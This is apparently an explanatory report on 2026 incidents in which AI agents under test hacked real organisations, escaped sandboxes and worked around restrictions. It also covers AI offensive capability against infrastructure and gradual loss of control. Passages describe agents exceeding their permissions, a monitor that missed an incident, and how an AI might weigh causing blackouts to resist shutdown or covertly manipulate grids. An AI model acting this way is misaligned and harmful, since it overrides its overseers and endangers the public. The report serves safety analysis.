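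- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python users install software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled that of its fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- An internal research model broke into the accounts of unrelated organisations. It stopped when it concluded that they were real.
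- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

The fourth case dated from January 2026, so it went unnoticed for about seven months. Two of the affected companies learned of the intrusions only when Anthropic told them, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), an account of the summer's incidents in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for further cases and found none of similar severity.

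Anthropic at first considered the cases closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation, but it had changed its mind by September. It re-ran Mythos 5 from various points in its transcript and added evidence that the environment was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but usually carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same outputs without the preceding story were much more likely to judge the system real.

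Anthropic concluded from this that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. It found no attempt to conceal actions, coordinate with other agents or pursue a goal beyond the exercise. The internal research model looked better because it stopped by itself, but the model usually continued the attack when Anthropic re-ran that case.

The finding of no concealment covers the models' actions, but it is less clear that Mythos 5 reported its beliefs accurately. It more readily acknowledged possible harm when told that no outside observer would see the answer. A model can also mislead its overseers without intending to. Anthropic later tested a monitor that reads models' reasoning and found that it would have missed this incident, because Mythos 5's reasoning, which repeatedly referred to a simulation, led the monitor to conclude that no real harm was occurring.

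In a simulation of the Mythos 5 case, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about these figures, partly because the newer models' output correctly described the scenario as a simulation.

### Cases at other companies and on other websites

Less is public about similar cases at Meta and Google. In August, Meta disclosed that a model under development had hacked an outside system after an independent testing company misconfigured the model's internet access, according to an article republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu as *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). In September, "Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI", in The Indian Express, reported that Google's model had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

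The UK AI Security Institute's case was different because it had deliberately given its agents internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during the institute's testing. GPT-5.6 Sol did too, in one case using an access token that another company's agent had left publicly accessible. The institute thinks one possible cause is that it had not told the agents exactly how they could use the internet.

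The clearest case of agents working around a person who was trying to delete their writing happened on a German wiki. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports that agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's posted 18,000 messages there over six weeks. They shared test answers and ways around their restrictions. When the administrator began deleting pages in alphabetical order, one agent created a backup page whose name began with "ZZZ" so that it would last longer, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*. The direct harm was small, but TechRadar's *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* reports that OpenAI kept the case private for weeks while it dealt with the Hugging Face attack. Outside researchers published their findings on 4 September.

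Later that month, OpenAI disclosed that agents searching US government websites over the summer had gone beyond their instructions. According to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026), one agent used developer keys it had found to collect Department of Education data, and another reposted information from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere. All the information was already public. The evaluation organisation Transluce also reported a failed attempt to hack an Education Department website, but OpenAI has not confirmed this.

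### The September escape and OpenAI's pauses

After the July attack, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks. Fortune (2026) reported that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning runs were still on hold when it announced the pause on 18 August.

The second pause followed an escape on 20 September. An agent training on a search task was supposed to use a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the network filter and reached a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI admitting that it had assumed in its safety case that the model could not reach the live internet. The escape happened even though the training process already penalised escapes of this kind.

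This time, automated monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and the alert reached human reviewers three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the affected run and then extended the pause to all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. However, TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that a kill switch failed. OpenAI described the incident as less severe than earlier ones and decided not to restart the affected run. The pause ended on 1 October, according to the dates in OpenAI's "Managing frontier AI risk" (November 2026).

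Eighteen minutes is a large improvement on nine days, but the two figures measure different things. In September the monitor detected an agent's attempt to get around a known restriction, whereas in July staff had to work out that several odd events were connected and that an attack on another company came from their own systems.

### Did anyone lose control?

Like the Hugging Face attack, the other cases do not meet the February 2026 definition of loss of control, because people stopped the systems without extreme cost. On Stix and colleagues' proposed scale, they count as deviations, unless the unpublished costs are far greater than those reported so far. The EU's Code of Practice is harder to apply. OpenAI could not reliably direct its agents in July, and its first attempt to correct the problem did not last, but shutting down the evaluation worked once staff decided to do it.

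Transformer called the Hugging Face attack a "textbook case of misalignment and loss of control", meaning that an AI had acted autonomously in ways its developers did not intend. That definition fits the attack, but it is broad enough to include a coding model that cheats on a test.

OpenAI temporarily lost oversight of its agents. Until 19 July it had the means to stop them but did not understand what they were doing. The loss was partly active, since the agents worked around controls, and partly passive, since staff saw warning signs and let the evaluations continue.

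In a September interview, the former US presidential candidate Andrew Yang repeated an unnamed laboratory leader's view that the escaped agents might have left instructions online telling other AI systems to copy them. This rumour would change this assessment if true, but OpenAI has not confirmed it. OpenAI has published research on self-copying instructions of this kind, but reports seeing them only in simulated training and testing.

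### Warning shots or security failures?

Some experts see the incidents mainly as security failures involving systems that were trying too hard to pass a test. In Scientific American, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research accepted the word "rogue" in the sense that the behaviour went far beyond what OpenAI intended, but not in the sense that a model had developed malicious goals of its own. Anthropic believes its own incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been properly isolated. On this view, better isolation, solvable tasks and faster monitoring would remove most of the danger.

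OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot". The agents were only trying to pass a test, but they collected credentials, took over servers and recruited one another, often after acknowledging that they had no permission. This supports a modest version of instrumental convergence, in which agents seek access and computing power even when their only goal is to finish a task. It gives little support to the stronger claim that they also try to survive. OpenAI's report describes no attempt to copy the model's weights elsewhere, and some agents ended their own runs.

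The two readings share the same facts but differ on how far the lesson applies to more capable systems. More capable agents might not have carried out this attack, because agents that understood the scorer would have submitted the flags they already had and stopped. But they could also have made the attack much harder to detect. OpenAI's staff opened their first security incident only because the agents sent so many requests that the package store crashed.

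## Could an AI system break into power, water and communications networks?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face took over servers and stole credentials, but as far as anyone knows they reached no pumps or generators. Critical infrastructure is the systems a society cannot do without, such as power, water, communications, finance and transport, and much of it is computer-controlled machinery. An intruder who wants to cut off a city's water has to get into the utility's computers and then make its pumps and valves behave in a particular way. Human attackers have often broken into such computers but have rarely made the equipment behave as they intended.

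### Sensors, controllers and safety systems

A water tank that supplies a small town might have a sensor that measures the depth of the water. A controller, which is a small, rugged computer, reads the sensor, starts a pump when the depth falls below four metres and stops it at six. Operators in a control room see the depth on a screen alongside hundreds of other readings, and can change the two limits or run the pump themselves. A separate safety device, such as a float switch wired to the pump's power supply, cuts the pump off at seven metres whatever the controller is doing.

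A power station is designed the same way. Controllers adjust fuel, steam and cooling water to keep the turbine at the right speed, while separate protective equipment disconnects the generator or shuts off the steam if something leaves its safe range. The whole grid must also produce as much electricity as people are using at every moment. When production and use differ, the frequency of the alternating current moves away from its target (50 cycles a second in Europe, 60 in North America), and protective devices disconnect equipment to prevent damage. Each disconnection may worsen the imbalance for the equipment still running, so a sudden imbalance can spread.

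Operational technology is engineers' term for the computers and controllers that run physical equipment, as distinct from the office network where staff read email and send bills.

### From the office network to the machinery

Office networks are easier to reach because they exchange messages with outsiders, and one employee who opens the wrong attachment may let an intruder in. They also resemble one another, so someone who has learned to move through one company's accounts can do much the same at the next. Two waterworks, by contrast, rarely have the same combination of pumps, controllers and settings.

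A well-run utility puts a barrier between its office network and its operational technology. The barrier usually has gaps, since managers want production figures in the office and suppliers maintain equipment remotely. An intruder who gets through may find old controllers that carry out any properly formed command, because their designers did not expect anyone hostile on the network.

Even then, an intruder who can send commands may not be able to produce the effect they want. To make the town's tank overflow, they need to know which of thousands of numbered values is the upper limit, which may require the utility's own drawings. Raising that limit to ten metres won't make the tank overflow while the float switch still works, and an operator may notice the depth on the screen. Careless commands are more likely to stop a plant than to produce a particular effect, because engineers design safety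 systems to shut equipment down when readings look wrong.

An intruder can do harm just by stopping a plant, and may not have to tamper with the machinery to do it. In May 2021, criminals locked office computers at Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the US East Coast. The company shut the pipeline for about five days because it did not know how far into its systems the intruders had got.

### What human attackers have achieved

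Stuxnet, malicious software that security researchers discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz. Most analysts attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither has admitted it. The plant's control network had no internet connection, so the software probably arrived on a portable drive. It changed the speed of the centrifuges while showing operators recordings of normal readings. Outside analysts estimated that Iran had to replace about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges. Iran continued to enrich uranium afterwards. Its makers needed detailed knowledge of this one plant and reportedly tested the software on centrifuges of the same type.

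On 23 December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, an attack that Western governments attribute to Russian military intelligence. The hackers had spent months in the office networks of three regional electricity companies, and they used the operators' own control systems to cut the power. They also erased computers and disabled equipment that staff needed to restore power remotely. Crews drove to the substations and switched the power back on by hand for all customers within about six hours, but the companies had to run parts of their networks manually for months.

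In December 2016, software known as Industroyer or CrashOverride automated much of this work at a substation near Kyiv, and part of the city lost power for about an hour. The attackers apparently also meant to disable protective equipment so that restoring power would cause physical damage, but that step failed because of mistakes in their software.

Well-funded teams with months to prepare caused blackouts of six hours and one hour, shorter than those many storms cause. Destroying large generators or transformers would be far worse, because they are often custom-built and take months or longer to replace. In 2015 the insurance market Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge imagined an attack that damaged 50 generators in the United States. In their scenario, restoring 90% of the power took up to three weeks, and the attack cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Whether anyone could do this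 is disputed. In a 2007 US government test, engineers wrecked a generator by remote command, but they had first switched off its protective equipment. Attackers may be able to reach separate safety systems, though. In 2017, intruders got into the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia, where an apparent error in the intruders' software caused the plant to shut down safely.

Disabling a communications network takes less knowledge of physical machinery than disabling a power or water system, because the network's product is data. In December 2023, attackers wiped thousands of servers at Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator, and about 24 million subscribers lost service, some of them for days. Ukraine's security service said the attackers had been in Kyivstar's systems since at least May. An AI system that can take over a company's office network is therefore probably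 closer to being able to disable a phone company than a waterworks.

### AI on simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute uses simulated networks, called cyber ranges, to safely measure how well AI models can attack whole networks. Two of these ranges are directly relevant to infrastructure. "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a company's office network, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. "Cooling Tower" simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

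In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, versus 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It did not finish Cooling Tower because it got stuck on that range's ordinary computing sections, so the result gives little idea of how it would have handled the industrial part.

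A newer version of the same model did better within weeks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that the newer version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10. With only ten attempts, three successes are compatible with a success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, and the improvement on The Last Ones could be chance. The Cooling Tower result matters more, because even one success shows that a model can get through both the office and the industrial parts of such a range unaided.

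Both ranges were easier than real targets. They represented small networks with no defenders, and the model started with access to the network. The tests also did not penalize it for actions that would have set off alarms. In Ukraine and at Natanz, the attackers had to stay hidden for months.

AISI has since built harder ranges. The hardest so far is Zero Energy, whose designers reviewed the network's security and did not plant a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved it in every run they completed, with their safeguards against hacking switched off. GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the Hugging Face attack, never solved it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12, and its quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of compute, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Again,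 no security team was watching, and a set-up error gave the model a head start.

*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy as an enterprise network, the kind a company uses for office work, so it has little to do with power stations despite its name. Neither Astra model seems to have public results on Cooling Tower, so the evidence on industrial targets is older and more limited than the evidence on office networks.

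It is also likely to become outdated quickly. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months, or nearly tripling each year. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, or almost sixfold growth in a year, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. But these tasks are self-contained computer puzzles that measure skill at finding and using software flaws. A model could be excellent at them without knowing how industrial equipment behaves, such as what happens to a boiler when its feed pump stops.

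### A simulated water plant and a real utility

The US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory has a detailed model of a water treatment plant that combines computers with physical equipment. In the summer of 2025, its researchers used Claude Sonnet 4 to re-create attacks on the model so they could test defences against them. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* reports the laboratory's estimate that re-creating the attacks took three hours instead of several weeks.

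The researchers had given Claude ready-made tools for many of the steps. When one failed, Claude detected the failure and switched to another known method. Defenders could use the time saved to repeat a test after every repair, but attackers would save time too. Human attackers have so far had to put months of specialist work into each target, which probably helps explain why there have been so few successful attacks on machinery.

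The clearest public case of AI being used in a real attack on a utility comes from Mexico. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker used Claude and OpenAI's GPT models to break into several Mexican government organisations. *AI in the Breach*, by the industrial security company Dragos, examines the part of this campaign aimed at the Monterrey area's water and drainage utility. Dragos analysed more than 350 files from the attack, most of them scripts that AI had written.

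The attacker got into the utility's office network in January and told Claude to explore it. Without being asked to look for industrial equipment, the model identified one server as a gateway to the plant's operational technology and a valuable target, and researched ways in. Its automated attempts to log in failed, and Dragos found no sign that the attacker reached the industrial systems.

Dragos concludes that AI provided no new way of attacking industrial systems. AI did make the attacker faster and supply knowledge of industrial equipment that the attacker did not appear to have. The lack of new techniques is reassuring, but AI could allow more people to use the existing ones. The intrusion Dragos assessed also took place before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

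### The warnings of late 2026

By the autumn, governments were describing automated attacks as a current problem. On 5 December the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) warned that largely automated campaigns had targeted organisations in several infrastructure sectors since at least October. The attacks involve ordinary AI tools, not superintelligent systems. An executive order directs US agencies to call artificial intelligence "super intelligence", as Skinner (2026) explains in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*.

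The FBI did not name victims or say how many there were. Skinner reports that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency has responded to "numerous" attacks that used automated AI tools, some on infrastructure organisations. The FBI's technical details concern reconnaissance, login systems and stolen credentials, which fit intrusions into office and cloud systems better than attempts to control machinery.

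British officials expect attacks on infrastructure to become more serious. In November, the country's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in *Cyber chief* of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. Its head, Richard Horne, blamed decades of "tech on the cheap" for leaving old weaknesses in place, as quoted in *NCSC annual review* (Constantin, 2026). On 1 December, the day AISI published its Zero Energy results, the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* said that AI's progress had changed the risk calculation for every organisation.

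These warnings are about people who use AI. ThreatRoundup's *FBI: AI Attack Kits Are Hitting Governments* (2026) notes that people still choose the targets and supervise the attacks. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) predicts that AI will make hostile groups faster and more efficient without changing their aims. An uncontrolled system would be a new kind of attacker, and its aims might not resemble those of a government or a criminal gang. The table compares the best-documented cases.

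| Case | Who chose the target | Who did most of the work | How far it got |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ukrainian grid, 2015 | People | People | Power off for up to six hours |
| Monterrey utility, January 2026 | People, though Claude singled out the industrial gateway | AI under human direction | Office network only |
| Cooling Tower, May 2026 | AISI | AI | Simulated industrial system, in 3 of 10 attempts |
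| Hugging Face, July 2026 | AI agents | AI agents | A company's servers |

There is no publicly known case of an AI system choosing by itself to attack infrastructure and producing a physical effect. Each has happened separately, though the physical effect was only simulated. In AISI's own testing, agents took unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs of a single test, according to its *Incident Report*, and the institute contained them within about an hour of discovering the problem.

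### How a failure spreads

An attacker would not have to break into every sector to disrupt them all, because they depend on one another. Water pumps and phone masts need electricity, and power companies need communications to coordinate repairs. How much a blackout disrupts other sectors depends mainly on how long it lasts. Suppose phone masts have batteries for four hours, a water company keeps a day's supply in its tanks, and hospitals have generator fuel for three days. A six-hour blackout cuts off phones for the last two hours and does little else. By the fourth day of a longer blackout, there is no tap water, and hospitals need more fuel but have to arrange deliveries without phones.

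Power and gas networks can depend on each other. During the Texas freeze of February 2021, grid operators cut power to keep the system from collapsing, and some of the cuts hit equipment that supplied natural gas to power stations, which left less gas for generating electricity. Restarting a grid after a total blackout poses a similar problem, because most power stations need outside electricity before they can produce any.

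Disrupting one network does not always disable another, and power can return quickly even after a large blackout. When an attack disabled satellite modems across Europe in February 2022, the operators of about 5,800 wind turbines could no longer monitor them remotely, but the turbines kept producing power. In April 2025, almost all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost electricity in a failure that investigators did not attribute to an attack. Engineers restored most of the supply by the next morning, with help from hydroelectric plants and connections to France and Morocco. An attack that hit neighbouring grids at the same time, or kept causing damage during the repairs, could take away that help.

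### Capturing infrastructure or destroying it

A superintelligent system would, by definition, be better at this work than the people who made Stuxnet. It could study the manuals for every common controller, simulate a plant from stolen drawings and practise on the simulation. With enough computers, it could do this for thousands of sites at once, so it would not be limited by the shortage of specialists that limits human attackers.

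Physical obstacles would remain. Nobody can reprogram a mechanical relief valve over a network, and some facts an attacker needs about a plant, such as which pump sticks in cold weather, may not be in any file. An AI system could try to get such facts from employees, or pay a contractor to make a change on site. People could also switch to manual control, as they did in Ukraine, if the utility still has enough staff who know how.

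An AI system able to cause a long blackout may have a reason not to, because it needs electricity and networks itself and, at least at first, people to maintain them. A data centre's backup generators eventually run out of fuel, so a long blackout could shut down the system's own computers. Suppose the system expects a 5% chance that people will shut it down this year if it does nothing, and a 30% chance that a large blackout would disable the machines it runs on. Causing the blackout would increase its risk of being disabled, even if doing so removed every other danger. If it then learned that engineers were about to switch it off, and put the chance of shutdown at 95%, the same blackout could reduce that risk. Destruction is therefore most likely when people try to regain control, or if the system has its own power supply. A system whose goal did not require it to keep running would not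 have this reason to avoid a blackout.

An AI system would usually have more reason to gain access to these networks and leave them working than to disrupt them. Governments already treat this as a realistic strategy for human attackers. In 2024, US agencies reported that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed group, had kept access to some infrastructure organisations for at least five years, apparently so that it could disrupt them in a crisis. China denied involvement. Hidden access takes little effort to maintain, and the attacker can still use it later if nobody finds it.

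Using the access as a threat is harder. To be believed, the system would probably have to reveal that it was inside, perhaps by causing a short blackout. Operators could then disconnect equipment and start looking for the intruder. A threat would work best if people could not quickly run the targeted sites by hand, or if the system had so many footholds that defenders could not be confident of finding them all.

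An AI system could avoid that problem by manipulating a network without shutting it down. With access to a grid operator's computers, it might alter demand forecasts so that planners send more power to the region where its data centres are, or delay maintenance that would take them offline. In a phone network, it could read the messages of people who were planning to shut it down. Each change could be small enough to pass for an ordinary error, and the power would stay on. At Natanz, staff apparently spent months replacing broken centrifuges without realising that someone else was controlling their speed.

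## How could people lose control of infrastructure without any attack?

A utility may give an AI system control of its equipment because the system does the job well, then discover years later that it can no longer run the equipment without the AI. This passive loss of control requires no intrusion, no deception and, at least at first, no misaligned goal. The utility may still have a working off switch, but using it would be too disruptive.

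### How reliance builds up

Delegation often starts with advice. An electricity company buys a system that forecasts demand, and its operators compare the forecasts with their own. The system's forecasts are usually more accurate, so after a year or two the operators stop checking. The company then lets the system act on its forecasts, puts fewer operators on each shift, and doesn't replace the ones who retire. Each of these decisions may be reasonable.

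Deferring to the AI can be the right choice nearly every time. Suppose the AI makes a wrong decision once in 1,000 and a skilled operator once in 100, and their mistakes are unrelated. When they disagree, the AI is right about ten times out of eleven, so an operator who learns from experience will stop overriding it. Always deferring is dangerous, however, if the AI's rare mistakes are far worse than the operator's.

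Meanwhile, the operators get out of practice. In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation leaves people the hardest part of a job, stepping in when something unusual happens, and takes away the routine work that kept them good at it. In a 2025 study, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues found signs of this among Polish doctors. The doctors found potentially precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before their clinics introduced AI for the procedure, and in 22.4% of those they did without AI in the three months afterwards. The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so other changes may explain part of the drop.

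Keeping spare staff and old equipment raises a company's costs. HSToday's *AI in Critical Infrastructure* lists competitive pressure among the reasons for adopting AI in infrastructure sectors. Governments have also encouraged adoption. The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed infrastructure providers to build AI into their daily operations, according to the American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026).

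### What US utilities have handed over so far

In *Load-Bearing*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) describe AI as becoming essential to managing the US energy grid, keeping transport safe and protecting communications networks. They compare this to the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet, and note that utilities have struggled with cyber threats ever since. They think the stakes are higher now, because a faulty AI model at a bank might only raise a needless fraud alert, while a faulty control system at a utility could cut off power or water.

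Most of the specific uses documented so far are more modest. King (2026) reports in *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* that utilities use AI to inspect facilities, model outages and serve customers. HSToday adds balancing loads and spotting anomalies on the grid. Apart from load balancing, these uses mainly inform decisions that people still make. Automation itself is not new, since conventional software has adjusted the output of power stations every few seconds for decades.

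How long a utility could manage without its AI matters more for loss of control than what it uses AI for, but a list of uses doesn't show this. On 17 September 2026, New York's regulators started an audit of AI use by gas, water and electric utilities, citing a "growing dependency" (Walton, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*, 2026). Utilities there will also have to report on their AI use twice a year (The News International, *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use*, 2026).

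Pendleton and colleagues emphasise that infrastructure and AI depend on each other, because AI needs electricity, water and telecommunications. A grid operator might rely on AI to restart the grid after a blackout. If the data centre running that AI had run out of backup fuel, staff would have to restart the grid without the AI.

They also worry that so few companies provide these services, a concern they first raised about cloud computing in 2024. Suppose 20 utilities each have a 1% chance of an AI failure on a given day. If the failures are independent, the chance that all 20 fail that day is practically zero. If all 20 rent the same model and any failure affects all of them at once, the chance is 1%.

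Pendleton and colleagues recommend that governments, companies and other organisations immediately apply established practices for making technology resilient. They expect AI to displace workers gradually, leaving people fewer chances to intervene in real time or reverse course, and they warn that correcting problems later could be prohibitively expensive. They also argue that investment in AI is now strong enough to pay for these measures. The case for acting early is persuasive, since maintaining a manual control room costs a utility far less while it still employs people who know how to use it.

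### A power grid in which every part works

Accidents can happen without anything breaking. Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which treats an accident as a failure of control. Safety engineers use its companion procedure, STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), to look for such failures in advance. They list the losses they want to prevent and the dangerous states that could lead to them. They then draw the loop of controller, actuators, process and sensors, and work out how each command could be unsafe and why someone might give it or fail to give it. Barrett and colleagues apply the method to human controllers who supervise a process that contains AI.

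Imagine a grid with a peak demand of 10,000 megawatts (MW), balanced by an AI that directs power stations, batteries and car chargers. The process is the grid together with the AI. Operators are the controllers, their screens are the sensors, and their actuators are the commands they can send, including one that switches the grid to manual control. Control can fail at any part of this loop while all of the equipment works as designed:

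- Sensors: The wind drops and leaves the grid 300 MW short. The AI expects it to pick up again, and covers the gap from batteries that hold 600 megawatt-hours. For two hours the operators see a perfect frequency on their main screen, and then the batteries are empty. Another screen showed the charge falling, but nobody had needed to look at it for years.
- Controllers: The operators' emergency plan relies on a gas power station that used to be able to add power within ten minutes. To save fuel, the AI now leaves it cold on most days, and a cold start takes hours.
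- Actuators: The operators switch to manual, and the AI hands over immediately. It had been sending new settings to 4,000 batteries and chargers every four seconds. A person who can set one device every five seconds needs more than five hours to go through them all once.
- Process: The AI keeps costs down within the limits its designers set. It balances the grid so precisely that the company closes power stations it once held in reserve.

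Closing those stations also makes it harder to switch the AI off without cutting power to customers. Suppose peak demand is 10,000 MW, and human operators need 15% more capacity than that to run the grid safely, while the AI needs only 5%. The company can then reduce its capacity from 11,500 MW to 10,500 MW. If the operators later take over, they can safely supply only about 9,130 MW at the peak, and must cut off nearly 9% of demand. A manager who suspects a fault in the AI must either switch it off and black out some customers, or leave it running and risk a blackout.

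STPA distinguishes four ways in which a command can be unsafe. The table applies them to the switch to manual control.

| Unsafe command | Example on the grid |
| --- | --- |
| Not given when needed | The manager suspects a fault but leaves the AI on to avoid blackouts |
| Given when not needed | An operator mistakes an unusual but sound plan for a fault, takes over and cannot keep the grid balanced |
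| Given at the wrong time | An operator takes two minutes to decide, but protective devices disconnect power stations within seconds |
| Kept up for the wrong length of time | The operator hands control back once the frequency looks normal, before anyone has found the cause |

Barrett and colleagues consider timing and duration especially difficult because AI can act much faster than people. They also give reasons why someone might not act even after recognising the need. Shutting a system down may cost revenue, disrupt an essential service or anger powerful investors, and managers who staked their reputations on a system may be slow to admit it has a problem.

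Controls can also weaken after several years without an accident, because managers may conclude that a safety rule was unnecessary when they have only been lucky. Barrett and colleagues therefore recommend regular audits to find weakened controls before an accident exposes them.

The blackout of August 2003, which affected about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, shows how much grid operators depend on their monitoring software. Alarm software at an Ohio utility had stopped working, and for more than an hour the utility's operators took the absence of alarms to mean that the grid was working normally. They could have noticed the failure sooner if they had been checking the grid by other means.

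Operators are most likely to have to take over in a crisis that the AI was not built for. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) argues that AI designed for uncertainty it can represent statistically struggles with cascading failures and with crises that exceed its training assumptions. The paper recommends limiting the AI's autonomy. Without such limits, operators who have rarely run the grid by hand, even in good weather, might have to do so during the worst storm in decades.

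### The flash crash of 2010

Interactions between automated systems can also be too fast for people to follow. On 6 May 2010, after markets had spent years adopting automated trading, leading US share indices fell and recovered in less than half an hour, and almost $1 trillion in market value temporarily disappeared. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) treats this "flash crash" as a precedent for gradual loss of control.

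US regulators traced the crash to one large order to sell E-minis, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. The seller's program was set to sell at 9% of the trading volume of the previous minute, whatever the price. High-frequency trading programs bought many of the contracts and rapidly resold them, often to one another. This raised the volume, so the seller's program sold faster. If the volume rises from 10,000 to 50,000 contracts a minute, for example, a program with that rule increases its sales from 900 to 4,500. The rule relied on high volume meaning that there were plenty of buyers, but much of the volume came from the same contracts changing hands. In one 14-second period, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. E-mini prices stopped falling after an automatic five-second pause in trading.

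The programs were not broken, but the crash may not have been entirely accidental. US authorities later prosecuted Navinder Sarao, a London trader, for placing fake orders that they said contributed to it. Economists still disagree about how much each factor mattered.

Something similar could happen on a grid if several companies' AI systems respond to the same signal. If electricity is 300 MW short and the price jumps, five systems that each release 300 MW from their customers' batteries will turn the shortage into a surplus of 1,200 MW. If that caused a blackout, the damage could be harder to undo than that of the flash crash, after which exchanges cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices.

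### From one company to a whole society

In "What failure looks like" (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano describes two ways a society could lose control. In the first, AI makes it easier to achieve what people can measure than what they want. A police force might use AI to reduce reported crime rather than actual crime, and an investor might become richer on paper while losing any say over how the money is used. As the reported results keep improving, people find it harder to tell that anything is wrong, let alone correct it.

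In Christiano's second way, AI systems seek influence. They might spread because they perform well, and cooperate while it suits them. Then a war, natural disaster or other shock causes some systems to fail, and the failures spread to others until people cannot recover. In this scenario, passive loss of control makes active loss of control possible, because the systems already run things that people need.

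In "Gradual Disempowerment" (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control even if no AI system seeks power. They think economies, governments and cultures serve people's interests partly because they need people. A company needs workers and customers, and a government needs taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does the work, both have less reason to care what people want. Changes in one area can also speed up changes in another. For example, a company that earns most of its money without employees can spend that money lobbying for rules that favour more automation.

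Kulveit and colleagues compare this to countries that live on oil revenue, whose governments depend less on taxing their citizens and are often less responsive to them. The comparison doesn't show that people would be permanently disempowered. Norway has large oil revenues and remains a democracy, probably in part because it had strong institutions before it found oil. People might keep more influence if they secure their rights and their share of the income before governments and companies stop needing their labour.

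*Reframing AI Loss of Control*, published in July 2026, proposes defining control as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them, which fits these cases better than the usual definitions. The AI on the imaginary grid obeys every command, so nobody has lost control of it by the definition of Bengio and colleagues. By the new definition, the operators have lost some control because they can no longer keep the power on without the AI. People can even lose control without an AI gaining any. For example, a court swamped with fake evidence made by AI may be unable to establish the facts.

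This definition also suggests practical tests, such as whether a utility's staff could run the network by hand for a week. However, it is broad, and the paper acknowledges that losses of control in this sense have existed for a long time. Most people in cities cannot grow enough food to live on, but this is not an alarming loss of control because farmers can grow it for them. The paper therefore insists on specifying who has lost control, and at what level. Dependence on AI becomes a different kind of problem from ordinary specialisation when no group of people can do the work anymore.

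### Would people notice and correct course?

One objection is that people would not let this happen. Owners lose money when their equipment fails, voters punish governments for blackouts, and regulators can order changes. New York's regulators have already taken an interest, before any disaster. People can also recover lost skills. In the mid-2010s, the US Navy resumed teaching officers to navigate by the stars, about a decade after stopping, partly because of concern about attacks on satellite navigation. And if AI systems remain aligned with their users, they could warn people about growing dependence and help them reduce it.

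Kulveit and colleagues reply that AI may weaken the means people would use to correct course. Workers at a power station can influence its owners by threatening to strike, but that threat means little once the station runs without them. Voters can still elect a new government, but it may be unable to switch off a system without cutting off their electricity. An owner who wants to return to human operators may lose customers to a competitor who keeps using AI.

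Regulators need people and working systems of their own. The Payne Institute's *Managing the AI Future* points out that the main AI governance frameworks assume institutions can keep enforcing them. Under stress, the staff, infrastructure and administrative procedures that enforcement requires are often among the first to fail. A regulator that relied on AI to inspect utilities might also miss faults that its AI shared with the utilities' own systems.

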